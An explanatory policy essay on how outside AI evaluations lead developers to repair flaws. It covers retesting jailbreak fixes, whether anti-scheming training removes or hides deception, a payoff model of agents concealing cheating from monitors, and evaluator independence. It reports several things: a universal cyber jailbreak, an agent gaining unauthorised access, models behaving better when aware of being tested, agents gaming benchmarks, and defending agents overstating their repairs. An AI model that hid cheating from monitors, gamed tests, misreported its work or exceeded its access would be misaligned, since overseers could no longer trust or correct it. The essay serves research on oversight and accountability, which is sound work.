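Both accounts come from companies describing their own repairs, and neither gives the success rate of attacks before and after. AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's post. NIST, CAISI's parent body, credits its staff with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies for details. These sources are good evidence that outside findings led to particular repairs, but much weaker evidence of how much they reduced the risk.

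A later case shows how the last step can fail. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the verified severe cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. That is reassuring about those attacks, but it does not replace a retest by the experts who developed the universal jailbreak.

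### Checking a repair

A company that has fixed the Swahili doses should be able to show that new questions also get correct answers, that nothing else has broken, and that somebody outside the repair team has confirmed both.

New questions matter because a repair can fit the reported examples too closely. Before retraining, the model got 15% of the pharmacist's original questions wrong. Suppose that after retraining it makes no errors on the 100 questions she shared with the company and eight on the 100 she withheld. The repair has then roughly halved the error rate, but it would appear to have eliminated the problem if the company tested only the questions it had.

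OpenAI applied this principle to Astra. In one set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not produced any of the training data. The company also replayed old jailbreaks to see whether any had started working again, and found no material regressions. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also turn incidents into tests. After Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to a real system, Anthropic ran two newer models through a simulated copy of the scenario.

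The side effects of a repair need separate tests. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicine would pass a retest that counts only wrong doses. The pharmacist should also measure how often the chatbot now refuses reasonable questions, and repeat her English tests.

SecureBio, an outside organisation, measured both sides of this trade-off for Astra's biological safeguards. They let through 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

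Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is. If there were 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, the new safeguards would refuse 37 more of the harmless requests and, on average, 0.167 more of the harmful ones. That is about 220 additional refusals of legitimate questions for each additional harmful request stopped, which may be justified to keep someone from making a pathogen but not to prevent a minor harm such as a rude joke. The real ratio will differ, because SecureBio's questions are not a random sample of what people ask. OpenAI's own biology tests showed a smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests, with the share allowed falling from 98.9% to 97.8%. OpenAI also reduces unnecessary refusals by giving vetted biologists more permissive settings.

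People who repair a failure tend to test what they had in mind when they made the repair, so someone else should retest it. For Astra, four private companies searched for jailbreaks and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI asked them for full records of their attacks so that it could reproduce any failure. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. As the GPT-5.5 case shows, the retester also needs the same version and settings that customers will get.

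### What a clean retest can show

Suppose the pharmacist puts 300 new questions to the repaired chatbot, chosen at random from those parents really ask, and finds no wrong doses. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Her result is therefore consistent with any error rate from zero to about 1%. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, in this case 3/300.

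How reassuring this bound is depends on how many people use the system. If 1,000 parents a week ask for a dose in Swahili, a 1% failure rate means ten wrong doses a week, which is far fewer than the 150 before the repair but still too many. For a system used a million times a day, the same bound allows 10,000 failures a day. A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses.

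The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every failure. If she notices only half of them, finding none in 300 answers is consistent with an error rate of about 2%. The questions must also resemble real use, because testing a system with 300 questions about paracetamol would provide very little evidence about how well it answers questions about antibiotics.

The bound does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose questions at random. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a filter. A test of 300 random wordings would have a 0.03% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others.

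Attackers can also keep trying. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and other safeguards surround the model. The risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the defence as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a fixed limit. The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard are another useful measure, provided that the experts and their access stay comparable between tests.

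### Evidence from software: stopping one attack and failing against the next

Blocking the reported attack may not be enough, even where exact patches exist. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair conventional software in five environments whose flaws were not public. Because the study did not test flaws in AI models, its results apply to repairs to AI models only by analogy.

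Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 periods in which a defending agent's code stopped the original attack and did not change between tests. In 92 of them (about 18%), at least one other attack still worked. Some of these periods came from the middle of a repair, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches.

Heldt and colleagues also let attackers respond to repairs. The attacking agent could read the defender's patch, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. An attacker also won if the repair failed to build or broke the software's normal functions, so those wins may include rounds without a successful new attack. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, and the rounds were not independent because the same sessions continued from one to the next. In one of the reviewed rounds, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked.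 The attacker then read the patch and found another way in.

The defending agents judged their own work poorly. In the nonpublic environments, 9 of the 12 sampled repairs that an agent had reported as complete scored less than full marks on the external tests. In another case, a patch closed the security hole but broke one of the software's intended functions. Retests that don't rely on the agent's report become more important as companies hand more repairs to AI agents.

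For AI systems, the obvious precaution is to let the retester devise new attacks on the repair. AISI did this with OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, using its knowledge of their design. Rerunning only the jailbreaks from the original report would have been a much easier test to pass.

### Fixed or only hidden

An AI model may behave better because it is being tested, whereas ordinary software does so only if someone has programmed it to. Training a model against a failure can teach it either to stop failing in that way or to avoid detection.

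OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tried to train scheming out of versions of o3 and o4-mini by teaching them to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI did most of the training. Apollo helped with the repair by building training environments, and it led the evaluations and the analysis, with limited access to the models' hidden reasoning.

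To check that the effect carried over to new situations, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments.

| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 32-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | About 2-fold |

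The last row comes from a separate OpenAI test that uses conversations representative of real ones, such as ones where ChatGPT claims to have finished a task it hasn't. OpenAI warns that the test's method differs too much for a direct comparison, and does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller. One possible reason is that the models had become more aware of being tested, which they mentioned more often after the training.

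Removing mentions of a test from o3's written reasoning roughly doubled its rate of misbehaviour. An effect of that size could explain only a small part of the thirty-fold reduction in covert behaviour after training, but the edits could not remove any awareness of the test that the model had not written down. The training probably reduced covert behaviour, though nobody knows by how much in ordinary use, and rare but serious failures remained even in the tests.

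In *Fixed or just hidden?* (November 2026), the evolutionary biologist Hochberg works out when a penalty would favour concealment. He compares penalties to the immune system, which kills the tumour cells it recognises and leaves the rest. In his mathematical model, an AI agent earns a reward of 1 for appearing to complete a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that the task is impossible. The developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating.

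Let d_O be the chance that the monitor detects open cheating and d_K the chance that it detects concealed cheating. Cheating costs the agent k in effort, and concealment costs a further c. After the penalty, the payoffs are:

Open cheating: 1 − d_O − k

Concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

Concealed cheating is more advantageous than open cheating if d_O − d_K > c, that is, if concealment reduces the risk of detection by more than the burden it adds. In that case, the penalty eliminates cheating on impossible tasks only if d_K > 1 − c − k.

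Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, k is 0.05, and c is 0.1. These numbers are invented. The payoffs on an impossible task are as follows.

| Action | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheat and conceal it | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |

The penalty changes the agent's best strategy from cheating openly to concealing its cheating. The monitor flags 30% of these tasks instead of 90%, so the developer sees a two-thirds improvement even though the agent still cheats every time. The monitor would have to catch more than 85% of concealed cheating to make giving up the agent's better choice.

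The penalty works better on tasks the agent is confident it can do. If effort takes 0.3 off the reward for honest work, the agent is left with 0.7, more than the 0.55 it would get from concealed cheating. Hochberg therefore expects agents to conceal cheating on tasks they believe may be impossible. Such tasks are common enough to matter. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

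Two other repairs avoid the problem in principle. A developer can remove the reward for cheating, for instance by fixing the flawed test that the agent exploits, so that the agent gains nothing by concealment. Alternatively, the developer can reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, and check a sample of the reports so that the agent doesn't use them to avoid hard work. The timing of this reward seems to matter. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network, rewards for reporting often failed to displace concealment if they were introduced together with the penalty, but worked in nearly all runs if they were present from the start of training.

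Hochberg is warning about what can happen, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested his argument's conditions in the training of language models. The general idea has some experimental support from a study he cites, in which researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI gives the risk of concealment as its reason for not changing the training rewards for behaviour that its misalignment monitors flag.

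Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models faced penalties from a deception detector. He looked for solutions that passed a visible test but failed hidden ones. Of the 119 runs with low detector scores, 75 had a gap of more than ten percentage points between the visible and hidden pass rates. A second check ran the same outputs through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the detector there. This removed 52 of the 119 runs, but 33 of the remaining 67 still had gaps that large. A low score on both checks was therefore poor evidence of good behaviour.

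The same data also count against the most pessimistic reading of his theory. Gaps above 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest one. Heavier penalties went with less misbehaviour in these experiments, even though the detector's scores did not reliably show which runs had improved. The penalties applied throughout training, so none was a repair made after a failure.

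Hochberg proposes telling a fix from concealment by comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that is better at detecting concealed cheating. In the invented example, if the independent monitor caught 80% of concealed cheating, it would flag 80% of the impossible tasks while the training monitor flagged 30%, and the 50-point gap would reveal the concealment. If the agent had stopped cheating, neither monitor would flag anything. The comparison fails if the agent has learned to evade both monitors or if their false alarm rates differ, so someone has to calibrate them on known cases first.

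An outside evaluator is well placed to keep the independent monitor, because a monitor inside the company may be used in the next round of training. Hochberg wants developers to report each repair to an independent body. Each report would state whether the repair penalised the failure or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result. The reports should leave out how the monitors work, since the agents in the July test read the benchmark's paper and code to find out how it scored them.

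## Whether developers act on outside findings

OpenAI and Anthropic have described repairs that followed outside tests, but companies choose which repairs to write about, so these accounts can't show how often findings lead to action. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler started with the findings and looked for a response to each.

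### How the Belfer study counted responses

The four researchers gathered 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Developers have no need to respond to a finding that their model did well on a test, so the researchers kept only adverse findings from empirical work on an identifiable model or developer. Each finding also had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' published safety frameworks. Finally, the researchers applied preset criteria for significant risk.

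| Stage | Findings | Share of the stage before |
|---|---:|---:|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse and trackable | 211 | 19% |
| Significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| No qualifying company response | 154 | 86% |

Using the developers' own frameworks was sensible because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard its own policy describes. Someone still had to judge which hazards were credible, and other researchers might have chosen differently.

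Only 25 of the 179 findings had a response that counted. A response counted only if the company itself publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk.

Two cases illustrate the definition, whether or not they are in the researchers' data. When OpenAI reported its repair of ChatGPT Agent, it described the attack and credited CAISI, so that response would count. The paper *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows how an eavesdropper can guess the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets, and records that xAI addressed the issue in August 2025. If that remark is the only public trace of xAI's repair, the repair would not count, because the company did not document it. A company's general statement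 that it keeps improving its safeguards would not count either, since it identifies neither a mitigation nor a finding.

The researchers also looked for uptake by policymakers and found it for 40 of the 211 trackable findings. Only one case involved binding action. Policy uptake matters because helping developers strengthen their systems is only part of a government evaluator's job. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, says its work on safeguards is also meant to help governments understand AI's risks. The figure of 40 is probably too low, because a finding can change an official's mind without leaving a public document, though binding action is much harder to miss.

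### What silence can mean

When no response is visible, the company may have repaired the flaw privately, announced a repair without crediting anyone, decided rightly or wrongly that no repair was needed, or ignored a serious hazard. These cases look the same in the data, so 86% is not the share of dangers that companies left unrepaired. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

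A little algebra shows how far apart the two quantities could be. Let r be the share of the 179 findings that led to an adequate repair, and v the share of those repairs that the company documented publicly and with credit. If every documented response was a real repair, then:

r × v = 25 / 179 ≈ 0.14

The count of public responses doesn't show how many findings companies repaired, because companies may not document every repair. If they document every repair, they repaired 14% of the findings. If they document one repair in five, they repaired about 70%, and if they document only 14% of repairs, they repaired everything.

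The value of v is probably well below one. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting on outside audits was inconsistent, even within a single company, and cite analyses suggesting that the quality of this reporting had declined. System cards, the documents companies publish alongside new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and a company that doesn't name an evaluator is unlikely to credit them with a repair. A new version of a model also contains many changes, and a company gains little by working out which report prompted which change.

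Confidentiality affects which findings enter the data. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outsiders who tested OpenAI's models before release worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish. They needed no approval to publish tests they ran independently on the released model. The data might therefore miss flaws that OpenAI repaired before launch. They might also miss unrepaired flaws, because a company can withhold approval to publish those findings.

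Asking the companies gives a better idea of r. *Whisper Leak* notified 28 providers of AI models in June 2025, gave demonstrations on request and delayed publication until November. By then OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had introduced defences, the last of them in October. Other providers declined to fix the flaw, for various reasons, and several had not responded despite repeated attempts to reach them. Some silence is therefore inaction, or at least a failure to answer. Four of 28 is also 14%, but only by coincidence. This was one privacy flaw, and companies may treat a dangerous capability very differently.

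Some companies may have needed more time. A finding published on 1 August 2026 was 109 days old when the Belfer study appeared. In ordinary software, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a repair. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, reports a median repair time of 148 days in the scheme's latest quarter, based on only 28 cases. Lack of time can excuse companies' silence about the newest findings, but the reports go back to March 2023.

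The 86% figure is therefore stronger evidence about accountability than about safety. A hospital that reads about a serious flaw in a model it uses usually cannot find out whether the developer acted on it, which is a problem even if developers made most of the repairs.

### Data that would separate repair from silence

The most direct check would be to repeat the tests. In a hypothetical example, researchers draw 60 of the 154 unanswered findings at random, evaluators try to reproduce them on the versions now in use, and 30 no longer reproduce. The share of all 154 that no longer reproduce would then probably lie between about 40% and 60%. Taking the midpoint and adding the 25 visible responses would give about 102 of 179, or 57%. A sample of this size would greatly narrow the current range of 14% to 100%.

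As with any retest, evaluators would need new questions as well as the old ones. They would also have to keep a separate count of findings about models that developers have withdrawn or released with open weights.

A retest does not show why a flaw disappeared. To find out, researchers need to know when the company learned of the flaw, when it changed the system, and what else it changed at the time. A report that arrived after the flaw was gone did not cause the repair. Researchers also need the company's reasons for leaving any flaw unfixed, because otherwise they could mistake a sensible decision for neglect.

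Companies could give this information in confidence to a neutral body that published only the totals, so that private repairs would be counted without becoming public. The Zero Day Initiative goes further and publishes the date of each report and each release, which made it possible for *SoK* to calculate repair times. Even with those dates, a median of completed repairs leaves out flaws that vendors never fix, so any register for AI should include unanswered reports in its figures.

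### Drug factories and audit firms

The Belfer Center researchers compared the accountability structures around AI evaluators with those of oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, inspired by those industries, could help AI companies respond more consistently. American drug factories and audit firms show two ways such mechanisms work.

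When inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration finish inspecting a drug factory, they give its managers a written list of the problems they observed, called a Form 483. The company has no legal duty to respond, but if it does so within 15 working days, the agency will generally consider the response before deciding whether to take further action. For serious violations, the agency can send the company a warning letter, which it also publishes. The agency normally asks for a written reply within 15 working days that explains each correction and gives a timetable for any that will take longer. It closes the case only after verifying that the company has made the corrections, often by inspecting the factory again. If the problems persist, it can refuse to approve medicines made there, block imports, or ask a court to seize products or halt production.

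Audit firms have a different incentive. The board that Congress created after Enron inspects each firm and gives it 30 days to comment in writing on a draft report. The board publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, so they can look for the same weaknesses again. If a firm violates the board's rules, the board can also fine it or revoke the registration it needs to audit public companies.

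The arrangement for auditors handles private repairs particularly well because a firm can avoid public embarrassment by correcting its controls, but must prove the correction to someone who can check it. An AI company that repairs a flaw privately today doesn't have to prove the repair to anyone.

A law can also require an answer without requiring a repair. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot impose its recommendations, but when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

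These comparisons have limits. Drug inspectors have a legal right to enter a factory, while most AI evaluators depend on an invitation. Inspectors can also check the factory against detailed manufacturing rules, and companies usually know how to fix a dirty production line. Nobody knows how to remove every jailbreak from a language model, so a duty copied directly from drug inspection would sometimes be impossible to meet.

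### What a duty to respond would contain

Some companies already accept parts of such a duty. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days and to share news of its investigation when it has something noteworthy to report, though the company decides what is noteworthy. For the medicines chatbot that gave wrong doses in Swahili, a fuller duty might combine that promise with the practices of other industries as follows.

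| Part of the duty | Requirement | Medicines chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider other than the finder confirms a serious, reproducible flaw | A second pharmacist gets the same wrong doses |
| Acknowledgement | Within 3 business days | The deployer and developer name a contact |
| Written reply | Within 15 business days, with reasons | Both accept the finding; the deployer has already stopped Swahili doses |
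| Repair date | Within 120 days, unless the company justifies a longer period | The developer promises a retrained model in six weeks |
| Retest | An outsider tests the version customers use | The pharmacist asks questions she had withheld |
| Public record | Dates, severity and status, without dangerous details | Parents can see that the repair is pending |
| Missed deadline | The record shows the failure, and any regulator with authority is told | The coordinator lists the flaw as overdue |

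The written reply is the most important part. A company should be free to dispute the finding, or to accept it and explain why no change is needed. Its reply would show whether it had made a reasoned decision or neglected the finding, which the Belfer figures cannot show. A bare denial should not be enough. When Popchanovska and colleagues classified responses to AI incidents in the press, they added a category for avoidance and denial, and they argue that such responses can prolong harm by blocking feedback that regulators, courts and the public need. Under a duty to respond, a company that denied a flaw would have to state what it had tested, so the finder could check whether both had tested the same version.

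The deadlines need some flexibility. Fifteen business days is far too long to leave a chatbot recommending triple doses, so the company should limit any immediate danger at once and use the remaining time to investigate. Retraining may take longer than 120 days, and some weaknesses have no permanent fix. In those cases, the company could meet its duty by showing that temporary protections work and setting a date for the next review.

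### Costs, and the risk to access

The present number of serious findings looks manageable. The 179 in the Belfer Center study arose over 42 months, or about four a month across all the developers concerned. However, a duty to answer would probably attract many more reports, including poor ones. *SoK* found that most software reports sent in bulk remain unfixed. In a campaign called Patch the Planet, 506 of 2,118 reports (24%) led to fixes. If every email triggered a legal deadline, staff would spend their time answering emails. Requiring outside confirmation before the deadlines begin would protect them, but somebody would have to pay for that work.

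A deadline can also tempt a company to block only the reported prompts, which makes it more important to retest with unseen attacks. Companies that fear lawsuits over what they acknowledge may have their lawyers make every reply as vague as possible. Letting companies give their fullest explanation to a reviewer in confidence would help, but a court might still demand to see it.

The most serious objection is that companies could avoid awkward findings by letting fewer evaluators in. Suppose an evaluator with deep access finds ten serious flaws and the company repairs three. Under a duty to respond, it would repair seven. But if the company reduced her access and she then found only four flaws, it would repair 2.8 on average, slightly fewer than before. Let F be the number of flaws she finds and r the share the company repairs, before and after the duty begins. The duty leads to more repairs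 only if:

F(after) × r(after) > F(before) × r(before)

With these invented figures, the duty is worthwhile only if she still finds at least five flaws. The calculation leaves out other benefits, such as warning customers, but it shows that the repair rate can rise even when fewer flaws are found.

The size of that loss would depend on what triggers the duty. If only invited evaluators could trigger it, a company could avoid the duty by inviting nobody. If a confirmed finding from anyone about a released model counted, refusing access would protect the company much less, because customers and academics could still report flaws. Companies could still avoid the duty by refusing access to models they use only internally, since outsiders cannot find flaws in those models without an invitation.

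When evaluators have access before release, it therefore seems wise to start with confidential replies, as for audit firms, and to publish the details only if a company misses its deadline. The existence of the finding should be made public once the model is released, even if the company has fixed the problem. Evaluators can negotiate such a reply clause in their next contracts without waiting for a new law. A company that refused would at least have to tell them before the work began.

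## Who chooses, pays and checks the evaluators

An evaluator who wants a promise of a written reply has to negotiate it with the company she is about to judge. That company has usually chosen her, and it decides what she can see. It can end the arrangement or decline to renew it, and sometimes it pays her. This gives her reasons to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks her to be.

Suppose the company behind the medicines chatbot hires an evaluator to review its claim that the chatbot gives safe doses. If her report is favourable, she has a 90% chance of another contract, worth $500,000 to her. If it is critical, the chance falls to 50%. If she leaves out a problem and someone finds out, the damage to her reputation will cost her $2 million. Let D be the drop in her chance of renewal after a critical report, V the value of the next contract, q the chance that someone exposes the omission,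 and L what she would then lose. She gains by leaving the problem out if:

D × V > q × L

With these invented figures, a critical report costs the evaluator $200,000 on average, so she is financially better off staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. Few evaluators would calculate this way, and many would report the problem regardless of the loss. The formula is still useful because a reform has to change at least one of its four terms to affect her incentives.

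The company's choice of evaluator can distort the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing the Swahili errors. If the company can hire them one after another and publish only a clean report, it has a 67% chance of getting one (1 − 0.8⁵).

Other industries have the same problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

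### Who tests the models, and with whose money

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation mentioned in 75 public system cards to the organisation that did the work and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 that were not, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

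The same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide most of the money for outside evaluators. The study found significantly more clustering than would occur if funders and evaluators were matched at random. An evaluator can therefore be independent of every AI company and still depend on a few donors. If one large donor lost interest in AI, several evaluators might have to shrink at the same time.

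The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers decide which evaluations to mention in a system card, so the figures leave out unpublished tests and most work that outsiders do after release. Counting evaluations also gives a short benchmark the same weight as a month of expert red teaming. The 68% therefore measures whose work developers cite when they release a model, and is a poor guide to how much effort or influence each side has.

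### Anthropic pays Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from the inside. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The $2 billion in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of these expected investments, not the price of a contract.

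If Anthropic spread its share evenly, it would spend $200 million a year, more than the £100 million Britain used to start its AI taskforce in 2023. The best argument for letting developers pay is that few donors could match that amount.

Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that it would pay directly because neither exists yet.

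The fee is only part of the conflict. Stanciuc points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When Anthropic announced an earlier commercial partnership with Accenture, it said that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get the tool and that the two companies would sell joint products to industries such as healthcare and financial services. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for hospitals, it would be criticising something its parent company, Accenture, sells, a conflict similar to Arthur Andersen's at Enron.

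Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which a small research group may not, and it is large enough that it could survive losing one client. But size did not protect Arthur Andersen's independence, and it matters less than whether the people who write the report depend on the relationship with Anthropic for their pay and promotion. Accenture could reduce the conflict by giving anyone who sells Claude no say in those decisions, and by publishing the terms on which Anthropic can end the work.

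Under the definitions in *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), Accenture is a second-party assessor, not a third-party one, because it has a contract with Anthropic. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction can blur in practice, as it does in embedded evaluation. Anyone who works inside an AI company has to sign some agreement with it, so an unpaid evaluator with a confidentiality agreement doesn't fit neatly into either category.

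### Is METR independent enough?

METR has avoided most of the financial conflict. According to METR, it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its money comes mainly from foundations, individual donors and pooled funds, with some from the UK AI Security Institute. It promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its assessments of companies. However, it uses large amounts of free computing time on the companies' models for evaluations and its own research.

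METR's funding rules have become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an older forum post that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says instead that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. There is a good case for this. An evaluator who works for free is asking donors to subsidise some of the richest companies in the world, and can take on only as much work as the donors will fund. METR's rule gives readers more reason to trust a particular report, but it would be hard to build a whole industry on it.

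SE Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small and lacks authority. The first criticism has some force despite the funding rules, because METR still needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building and rules about money don't prevent friendships. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes how such friendships affect embedded auditors. They get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it harder to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

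Evaluators can work on site and still be independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power. But a government inspector at a power station can return the next year even if the managers dislike her report, and METR cannot be sure of that at Anthropic. Rotating the evaluators' staff would help because a new team has fewer personal ties to the company, though it would spend its first weeks learning how the company works.

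METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) stated publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. This counts in METR's favour, because an evaluator afraid of losing access would probably have softened that criticism. But one critical review doesn't prove that METR has never softened others, since readers cannot see criticisms it left out.

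The other two criticisms are largely correct. METR's website names a few dozen people, while its work covers several of the largest AI companies. It has no legal power over any of them and has not claimed any. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. People confuse METR with an auditor because they want one and METR is the closest available. These limits are reasons to add other evaluators and give some of them legal powers, but not to ignore what METR finds.

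The case for starting with imperfect evaluators is that the realistic alternative in 2026 is mostly developers testing their own models. People also need to try embedded evaluation before anyone can write good standards for it, and they learn the work by doing it. This argument is harder to accept because temporary arrangements often don't end.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and let each factory hire and pay its own auditor. When Duflo and colleagues began their study more than a decade later, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. They were unreliable even though audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three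 years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator then ran an experiment with 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

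| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineers from independent colleges, who remeasured a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

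The engineers also made unannounced checks at some factories under the old system so that the two systems could be compared. At those factories, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a reduction of about 80%.

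Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one. The change in incentives therefore improved their reporting, and the new system didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report.

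This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers assigned the factories at random and measured the effects on pollution itself. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. With checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Random assignment of auditors alone would not help if the fee were too low to cover the work, and a higher fee alone would not stop factories from paying for a better report.

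Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs in at least two ways. An engineer can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument, whereas much of an AI evaluator's report is judgement. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories, and without one an accurate report might change much less.

The old system also shows that a flawed arrangement can last for years. Certificates, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing a licence all existed on paper for 13 years before the experiment, even though everyone involved knew they weren't working. Any developer that pays its own evaluator as a temporary measure should therefore set a date for ending the payments or moving them to a fund it does not control.

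### Remedies for AI

Each of the main proposals deals with a different part of the conflict.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | One developer's power to stop an evaluator's pay | The developer's choice of evaluator, and the industry's shared interest in leniency |
| Assignment by a public body | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | The developer's control of access, and the public body's own motives |
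| Accreditation | Unqualified evaluators and some hidden conflicts | The wish for repeat business |
| Cooling-off period | The hope of an immediate job with the company | Fees, and friendships made on site |
| Liability | Freedom to be careless at no cost | Mistakes that nobody discovers |
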